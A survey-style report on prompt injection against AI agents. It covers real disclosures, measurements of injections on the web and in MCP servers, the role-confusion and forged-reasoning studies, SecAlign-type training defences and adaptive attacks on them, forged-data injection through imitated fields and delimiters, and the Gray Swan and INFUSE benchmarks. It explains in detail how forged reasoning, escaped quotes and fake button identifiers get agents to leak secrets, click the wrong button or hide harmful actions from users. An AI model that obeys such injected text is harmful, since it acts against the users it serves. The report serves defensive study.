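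*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another group of disclosures from July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension started one of Claude's nine built-in tasks with a forged mouse click, and Claude for Chrome did not check that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had let the agent act without asking. The Cline case remains the better evidence of real harm, because Manifold's attack was a research demonstration that used a forged click instead of injected text and required a hostile extension on the victim's computer.

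### How common attacks are in the wild

These cases show what an attacker can do with an agent's access, but not how often anyone tries. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases. Most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand.

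In many of the remaining injections, site owners planted jokes that would change an assistant's tone, asked it to add context to its summaries, tried to get it to recommend their business over competitors, or tried to drive AI readers away. One site tried to do this by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and several that would delete the files on a user's computer. It judged the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed, and saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

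The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also doesn't measure how many agents read these pages or followed the instructions in them, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance that a particular agent will be hijacked.

The search probably missed the most careful attacks. Common Crawl leaves out private email, most social media and pages behind a login. An email like the one in EchoLeak would not have been in the archive, and even if it had been, the search phrases might not have matched it, because it was worded like a note to a colleague. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers can automate their own work.

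The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several unrelated domains and took this as a sign that some attackers share organised tools. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents in this way.

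Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including ordinary code packages, MCP servers and agent skills. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, which hides instructions in the text that describes a tool to the model, and 16% ran suspicious code when installed or loaded. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained one of these two kinds of hidden instructions, and none ran suspicious code when installed or loaded. Ox concludes that in these two groups, attackers now rely more on instructions to the agent than on malicious code.

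The percentages apply only to components that Ox had already flagged, and the report of its findings does not include the number of those components. If Ox flagged 1% of all MCP servers, about one server in 450 contained such instructions, and if it flagged 10%, about one in 45 did. Ox also sells security products, so it benefits when customers see a new threat that their existing tools miss. Of all the MCP server builds that Island, another vendor, examined, about 3.3% had at least one sign that they might manipulate the agent or the person reading its output. Some of those signs are just suspicious phrasing or formatting, so this figure also counts possible attacks, not hijacked agents.

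## Why models do not reliably tell instructions from data

EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration both worked because a model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data. The fix for SQL injection does not work for language models, because it relies on the database to keep commands separate from data, and models have no component that does this.

### The boundary in a database

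When a program builds a database command by joining strings, it puts quotation marks around the text a user enters, such as a name. If the user types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as part of the command.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database's parser fixes the command's structure before the database handles the name. If the visitor types quotation marks or a whole command, the database searches for a customer with that name, without needing to recognise the text as an attack.

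In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. The user's request and a stranger's email both influence that prediction, and no separate step determines which of them counts as instructions. Developers can try to detect injections, mark the data, or train the model to favour real instructions. In David C's view, all three try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

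He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the problem Hardy described at Tymshare. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he believes they can only reduce how often a model gets confused and how much harm that causes. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Nothing in the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data. A system that predicts text can still learn to respond differently to text with different labels, but this argument doesn't show how well it could learn to do so. Experiments are needed to measure how far current models have learned it.

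### When the label and the style disagree

The most detailed experiments are in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which examines how models use role labels such as "user" and "tool". Reasoning models also have a label for their chain of thought, the working they write before an answer.

An attacker cannot normally insert a real label. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), an essay by the same researchers that accompanies the paper, explains that the provider's software adds the labels and converts any imitation a user types into ordinary characters. This would be enough to protect a database, because its parser always obeys the real markers. The researchers wanted to know whether a model obeys the real labels as consistently.

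To find out, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. In ordinary conversations, text with the user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn the style instead of the label. They therefore took 250 passages of neutral web text and wrapped each in the different role labels, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model. Because the words were identical in every version of a passage, only the label could account for a difference in the activations.

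For each token t with activations h(t), the probe estimates the probability of each role. The score for reasoning, for example, is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h(t))

where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. The researchers defined "Userness" and "Toolness" in the same way.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's messages scored 3%. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness.

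In a larger test that was closer to a real injection, the researchers moved the users' messages in 200 conversations under the tool label, where the text of a hostile web page would appear. If models relied on the label, Userness should have dropped to about zero. In four open models it stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

The probes had learned only the effect of labels, yet they responded strongly to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that a label and a matching style shift the activations in overlapping directions, and that style has the larger effect when the two conflict. They call the result role confusion.

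The history of role labels makes it plausible that models rely on style to identify roles. In the GPT-3 period, according to the essay, people got useful answers by typing the speaker's name before each turn, and the model continued the pattern. Providers later replaced the typed names with protected labels. In normal use the label and the style agree, so a model that relies on style usually gets the role right, but an attacker can write text whose style doesn't match its label.

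### The forged-reasoning test

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to fake that reasoning by copying the style. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another model write a short passage that imitated the target's reasoning style and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They added the passage to the request, sent both as one user message, and did not revise the text if the attempt failed.

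Researchers tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the forged reasoning, but when it was added, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average. The success rate was above 80% for three of the models and between 17% and 52% for the other three, all versions of GPT-5.

The user is the attacker in that test, which makes it a jailbreak. A second test used indirect injection. An agent with a shell had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. When the page also contained forged reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. The researchers counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if it failed.

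The style of the forged passages affected their success far more than the quality of their arguments. Passages that justified a request by the colour of the user's shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for sensible-sounding ones. When the researchers had a model reword each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single characteristic phrase, "The user", lowered success from 61% to 42%.

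The essay also reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. It suggests that they have learned to distrust text that looks like reasoning, including their own, rather than to read the labels. If so, the improvement protects against one known style of attack and may make the models' own reasoning less useful to them.

Most attackers do not forge reasoning, so the researchers also tested ordinary injections on gpt-oss-20b. They placed the same upload command in 212 frames, some stating in plain text that the command came from the user and others attributing it to a tool. The probe measured the command's Userness before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

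### Whether role confusion causes the attacks

CoTness can predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring the cause. Rewording a forgery changes its CoTness, but it also changes many other things about the text, and one of those could be what makes the attack fail. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, made this point after replicating the main effects on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card, comparing the measurement to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill even though cooling it would not cure them.

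Mogford tried to settle the question by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while leaving the text unchanged. Pushing the activations towards or away from "reasoning" hardly affected whether attacks succeeded. However, the method was too weak for this to count for or against the theory, because a control that should have changed the outcome barely did so either. The control used a pattern built from the difference between successful and refused attacks.

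He then replaced the activations for a forged passage with those for its reworded version. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had a similar effect. Two of his other findings count somewhat against the theory. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and CoTness no longer predicted success when he compared passages in the same style. He used only 16 harmful questions and considers the question unresolved.

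One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post that the probe detects a by-product of role confusion, so steering along its direction need not change behaviour. The stronger evidence for causation is the test with the fixed upload command. Only the frame around the command changed, and the command's Userness and success changed together. Any hidden factor behind both would have to follow the declared role so closely that it would amount to role perception. The author accepted that the forged-reasoning evidence is weaker, because rewording changes so much at once. The argument about the frames is good but incomplete, because a frame that resembles the start of a new message could make a model more likely to act for reasons other than role perception.

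A steering experiment in July 2026 narrowed this gap. It derived a pattern from the model's activations for the same command when labelled "from the user" and "from a tool". Adding the pattern to the tool-labelled command raised attack success on gpt-oss-20b from almost nothing to nearly 80%, much more than adding random patterns did. Subtracting it from the user-labelled command reduced success almost to zero. This is the best evidence so far that role confusion causes ordinary injections to succeed, though it comes from one small model. The pattern may also include something besides role, such as a general readiness to act on the text. The experiment did not test forged reasoning.

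The practical problem remains however this dispute ends, because the labels were correct throughout the original tests and did not stop the attacks.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

Developers have tried to strengthen the labels through training. Ye and colleagues recount that Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024 and trained models to prioritize system text over user messages, and to use tool output as information without obeying instructions in it. Later studies found that models often failed to follow this hierarchy.

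StruQ, another early method, gives untrusted data its own message type and trains the model to ignore instructions there. Software can guarantee that the data stays in that type, much as a placeholder in a parameterised query keeps input separate from the command. But the model still has to ignore any instructions the data contains.

SecAlign keeps the separate message type and adds a stronger form of training. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe how it works:

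1. Take a request and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. Mark the recipe as the preferred answer and the answer about yoga as the rejected one.
4. Adjust the model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

For an altered input x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the last step minimises this quantity, called the loss:

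loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket equals zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the recipe becomes ten times as probable and the yoga answer a tenth as probable, the bracket rises to about 4.6 and the loss falls.

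The formula rewards a difference between two probabilities on the inputs the developers chose for training. It does not prevent the model from following an instruction in the data, and it has no term for inputs the developers did not anticipate, which an attacker can write.

Chen and colleagues found that a model can learn the wrong rule from training against prompt injection. The original SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model could satisfy the training examples by ignoring the last instruction in the last message, whoever wrote it. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it produced nothing, because the user's request came last. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated work with email, banking and travel, this model completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended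 version.

Their improved method, Meta-SecAlign, places about half of the false instructions at the beginning of the data. The share of completed tasks rose to 84.5%. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any defence. This is a real gain with little loss of usefulness. But the fixed attacks never succeeded against the earlier model, even though it followed a rule that nobody intended, so a low attack success rate alone could not have revealed the mistake. Chen and colleagues present their work as an initial step, not a solution.

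Attackers who can search for new wording succeed more often than the fixed tests suggest. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) tested attacks that used full access to a model's internals to try to make it print a chosen word. A standard automated search succeeded in 28 of 40 cases against one model defended with StruQ and 23 of 40 against another. SecAlign was considerably stronger, but a search designed around the models' architecture still succeeded 57.5% of the time against one model defended with it.

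Meta-SecAlign has the same difficulty. *PISmith* (2026) found that fixed attacks seldom worked on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model, but attacking models trained by trial and error succeeded far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised against a specific defence, defeated twelve defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

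Training-based defences are still improving. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that its method held the most effective of six adaptive attacks to a success rate of 7.5% on one small model and 5% on another. On the first model, successful attacks needed a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 against Meta-SecAlign. This makes attacks harder, but the model still has a learned preference rather than a rule it always follows. A parameterised query protects against every input in the same way, whereas a trained model's protection may not generalise to new wording.

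### Agent data injection: forged facts without an order

All of this training depends on the attacker's text containing an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that don't need one. The attacker disguises untrusted text as data that the agent has good reason to trust, such as a sender's name, a button's identifier or the record of an earlier tool call.

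Suppose a user asks the office assistant to find the bank account number their manager sent and enter it in a payment form. The mail tool returns each message with separate fields for the sender and the body. A stranger sends an email whose body imitates this layout, so it seems to contain a second message with the manager's name as sender and the stranger's account number in the text. The model may treat this single email as two, one of them from the manager, and enter the stranger's account number in the form.

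Choi and colleagues use two formulas to show how this differs from an ordinary injection. Let I be the genuine instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text. ∥ means two texts are joined, and ≈ means the model produces almost the same output.

Instruction injection: LLM(I, D_T, D_U ∥ D_A) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, D_T, D_U)

Agent data injection: LLM(I, D_T, D_U ∥ D_A) ≈ LLM(I, D_T ∥ D_A, D_U)

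The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker writes in the same place both times. In the first case, the text acts as an instruction. In the second, it acts as a trusted fact, and the agent keeps doing what the user asked.

A perfect detector of instructions would therefore correctly pass the email about the account number, because the email contains a name and a number but no order. The same words would be harmless and useful if the manager had written them. They are dangerous because of who wrote them, and checking whether the text gives a command does not reveal that.

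Instructions are sometimes harder to tell from data. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub. An attacker posts a comment that imitates a second maintainer comment and includes a command to run. If a strict detector flagged that command as an instruction, it would also have to flag the maintainer's real fix, which the user wants the agent to apply.

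#### Why escaping does not help

The forgery relies on delimiters, the punctuation that separates one field from the next. SQL injection does too, but there the attacker must use the exact characters that the parser recognises. Developers often defend against it by escaping, which means putting a backslash before a quotation mark so that the parser reads it as ordinary text.

Models often still read the escaped mark as a real delimiter. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on JSON, a common format for tool results. The forgeries succeeded between 31% and 43% of the time. On GPT-5.2, curly quotation marks and even dollar signs worked about as well as escaped marks. On simplified web pages, where the attacker could use the real delimiters, success rates ranged from 33% to 100%.

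Removing every suspicious character from untrusted fields cut attack success on JSON to 3% or less. It also damaged the links and file paths that ordinary tasks need, and the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

#### Tests on products and defences

The GitHub attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In another attack on the same three products, a proposed code change could include a fake record of a code review, and the agent then moved to merge the change without inspecting the real code. In an attack on web agents, a planted product review imitated a "Read More" button but reused the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. This could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click the wrong button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily guess.

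Asking the user for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but did not say which button. The coding agents gave a reason for asking to run a command, but they based it on the forged facts, so it looked sound.

The researchers also added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2 with various defences:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
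|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Detector that screens incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads outside content | 40.7% |
| Random suffix on the name of each data field | 28.7% |
| Rules that restrict each tool call | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

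The detector flagged none of the 108 forged-data attacks, although it flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections. The second model allowed 94 of the forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one referral. It checked for actions that departed from the user's request, and the actions in these attacks did not. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence.

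Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same model without added defences, so its resistance to known injected instructions had not carried over to forged facts. The roughly 250-fold difference in success rates does not measure how much harder forged facts are to resist, because the 935 ordinary attacks came from an existing benchmark and the forged-data attacks were new. Developers may be able to train models to recognise forged data as well.

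According to The Hacker News, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have confirmed that the attack is valid, but Choi had not heard of any released or planned fix. No one has publicly reported its use outside research. An attacker must know how the agent formats its data. They can often learn this by reading the code or inspecting the traffic if the software runs on the user's computer. Choi's team had to get the models to output formats hidden on a provider's servers, and succeeded with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

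## Whether larger and more capable models resist better

Whether larger models resist injected instructions better depends on what "larger" means, because people use the word for three different properties. Size is the number of parameters, the values that a developer adjusts during training. Capability is how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or practical work. Safety training is training meant to stop the model from following instructions it should not follow, such as the SecAlign method.

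A company's most expensive model tends to have more parameters than its cheapest and to score higher on capability tests, and it may also have had more safety training. If it resists injection better, researchers cannot tell from that comparison alone which of these differences is responsible. The leading companies seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders often have to guess a model's size from its name and price.

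To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, researchers would compare models of different sizes trained in the same way, and compare one model with and without safety training. Such pairs exist for some open models, but the largest tests compare finished products.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two public competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

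More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable in that competition, but with large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much higher on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates.

The second competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents with tools such as email, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a final answer that gave the user no sign of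 it.

In one scenario, similar to the office assistant's morning summary, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the inbox contains a marketing message with an injection. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and presents the rest as normal.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures cover 37 scenarios because the organisers excluded four from a preliminary round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Opus 4.5 in 13.

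#### The correlation with capability

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was r = −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. A straight-line relationship with GPQA Diamond scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in attack success rates. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and vulnerability were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time.

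With only 13 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from greater capability, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. The result does show that capability is a poor guide to how well a particular model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

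#### What the rates measure

The competition gave attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email would not have. Participants could read the whole conversation before their injected text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any extra filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

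Other features of the scoring lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the checks on its final answer. Participants could also try an attack without submitting it for judging, and the total number of attempts used to calculate the rates includes these. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the danger to one company.

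Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. Participants saw only anonymised model names, so they are unlikely to have favoured Claude. A more serious problem is that a few skilled people produced many of the successful attacks, so their choice of targets could affect the results.

#### Attacks that transfer between models

After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because each attack had already worked at least once. The rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

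Attacks that had beaten a robust model often worked on weaker ones too. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

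Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants may have already adapted text from one model to another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, a company that switches models to avoid an attack may find that it works on the new model too.

### INFUSE: longer tasks in a real shell

In the second Gray Swan competition, the agent had only one turn to respond to the hostile text. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested longer jobs, such as fixing a bug or setting up software. The agent worked inside an isolated container and ran one shell command at a time. The benchmark has 40 jobs and 56 prepared attacks, placed in files, settings and program output. The attackers' aims included stealing credentials, creating administrator accounts and installing poisoned packages.

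The researchers tested 19 models in a total of 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each agent had acted on the injection. A separate program looked for concrete evidence, such as an altered file, and counted success in 15.4% of runs.

In a sample that was also labelled by humans, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the human labellers thought the agent had complied. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases in the sample, so this error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Judges from three companies ranked the models in nearly the same order when they scored the same 2,996 runs, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates.

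Attack success correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, at r = −0.28, close to the Gray Swan figure. However, the plotted data cover only 16 of the 19 models. The missing models include GPT-5, a capable model with an above-average attack success rate, which would probably have weakened the correlation, and GPT-5.4, which would probably have strengthened it.

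The OpenAI models show how irregular the pattern is:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, according to the judge | Attacks that left evidence found by the program | User's task completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |

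Attacks succeeded about three times as often on the full GPT-5 as on GPT-5-Nano, its smallest version. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 on both measures, but the improvement looks much smaller in the program's count.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Each job had a spending limit, and Sonnet 4.6 often reached it before finishing. An agent that stops early may not have read the hostile text or had the chance to act on it. The program found evidence of success in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, more than three times the judge's 3.2%.

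#### Defences and other harnesses

The researchers tried several defences on five models, on jobs where attacks were especially successful. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 58.2%.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's original request | 14.3% |
| Markers around everything the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
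| Screening by Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Screening by Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The repeated instruction worked best. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed many more of its ordinary tasks, but Gemma 3 12B completed fewer. Nobody had rewritten the attacks to get around the new instruction. Some models were not run on the same jobs under every defence, so small differences between these averages mean little.

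Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Progent and CaMeL, two systems that check an agent's commands against rules outside the model. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success, and with Progent the rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The adaptations had to interpret free-form shell commands, so these results do not apply to every version of the two systems.

Changing the harness also made a large difference. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, job and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of this drop may be chance, since cases chosen because they succeeded will tend to succeed less often when repeated. Even so, a model's attack success rate in one harness is not a reliable estimate of its rate in another.

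### Comparing sizes within one family

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in training. In INFUSE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was less vulnerable than the 3-billion one (22.0% versus 29.9%). Gemma 3 also improved with size, from 18.7% at 12 billion parameters to 13.8% at 27 billion. Qwen2.5 got worse, from 20.9% at 14 billion to 25.7% at 32 billion. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than both Qwen2.5 models, at 10.4%, but it comes from a newer generation, so its training differs as well.

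*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) examines five sizes of Qwen2.5. Among the versions that handled ordinary tasks reliably, attack success rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The researchers had compressed the largest version to fit on a single graphics card, which could have affected its result. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy on ordinary tasks, had an attack success rate of 27.1%. The two families differed much more than the two Qwen sizes did.

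*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison. It tested 34 models with 210 of the strongest attacks from a set of 194,331 collected from players of an online game. When the models answered without reasoning first, larger models in a family had no significant advantage over smaller ones and sometimes did worse. With reasoning, larger models resisted the attacks modestly better, but most of that gain came between the smallest versions and the next size up.

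The clearest separation of size from safety training is a small experiment in INFUSE, which compares two Llama models with versions trained by the SecAlign method:

| Model | Original | With SecAlign training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Before the training, the larger model was no safer than the smaller one, and the difference was within the margin of error. The training reduced attack success by 55% on the smaller model and by 74% on the larger one. The attacks were fixed, and adaptive attacks succeed much more often against SecAlign models. The comparison is still good evidence that training mattered more than size here.

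Training against prompt injection may work better on larger models. *TRACER* (2026), a study of another training method, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average attack success rate of 9.4% after one pass through the training data, lower than the best result for a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger model gets this possible benefit only if its developer trains it against injection.

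### Evidence that more capable models do better

In the second Gray Swan competition, the more capable Claude 4.5 models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku (the smallest), 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. Only Haiku had reasoning switched on, so if reasoning helps, the gap between Haiku and the other two may be larger under equal settings. However, Bazinska and colleagues ranked Haiku 4.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.5 when both used reasoning, so the order within this family apparently depends on the test.

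Google's newer model also resisted attacks better than its older one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks, at most 369 of 2,679, had been designed to beat it. Even if all of these had worked again, excluding them would lower its rate only to about 36%, so most of the improvement would remain. People outside Google don't know whether the improvement came from greater capability or from better training against injection.

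Reasoning appeared to help Kimi K2. The reused attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version that reasons before answering and 35% on the version that does not. Here the bias instead works against the reasoning version, because it had taken part in the competition and was tested again on attacks that had succeeded against it. In the tests by Bazinska and colleagues, reasoning made most models more secure but two of the smallest less secure. Zou and colleagues had found only a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini.

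The best evidence that capability helps is the clear correlation Bazinska and colleagues found between security and an index of how well models perform as agents. They suggest that better models are less likely to confuse the developer's instructions with those from outside. But the two most capable models in their comparison, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 with reasoning, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The players also developed the attacks against seven models, most of them older, so newer models faced attacks designed for other models.

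### Why capability can cut both ways

For an injection to work, the agent has to reach the hostile text, accept the instruction in it, and carry the instruction out correctly. If a is the probability that the agent reaches the text, b the probability that it then accepts the instruction, and c the probability that it then succeeds in carrying it out, the attack succeeds with probability

p = a × b × c

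In an invented example, a weak model reaches the injected text half the time (a = 0.5), accepts the instruction in 60% of those cases (b = 0.6), and carries out 40% of the instructions it accepts (c = 0.4). The attack succeeds 12% of the time. A more capable model is half as likely to accept the instruction (b = 0.3), but it nearly always reaches the text (a = 0.9) and usually carries out what it accepts (c = 0.9). The attack now succeeds about 24% of the time, even though the model is better at rejecting the instruction.

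The OpenAI results in INFUSE fit this explanation. The judge counted GPT-3.5-Turbo as compromised in 16.8% of runs, but the program found evidence in only 7.5%. The two figures were almost the same for GPT-5. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements between the judge and the program. When only the judge counted a success, the most common reason was that the agent had begun to follow the injection without achieving the attacker's aim. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's job and completed both.

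The evidence is weaker that capable models are more exposed because they get further through a job. Models that took more steps on jobs without an attack had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But for any single model, attacks succeeded no more often in longer runs than in shorter ones, so something else about those models may explain the pattern.

#### Models that act on stray instructions

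A more capable model may also be more likely to follow instructions it finds in a text. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Curse of Helpfulness* with harmless instructions left over from ordinary work, such as an editor's request to revise a paragraph. They put three of these into each document and asked models to translate it, extract information from it, or do a similar task. A model passed only if it did the task correctly, kept the right format, and ignored all three instructions.

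The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the time, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6% of the time. Larger models gave the distracted answer a probability closer to that of the correct one. Su and colleagues think these models infer what the document's author wanted and wrongly treat the notes as requests. Leading commercial models generally did better than the open ones, and further training improved robustness by up to 15.5%, so larger models need not be less robust.

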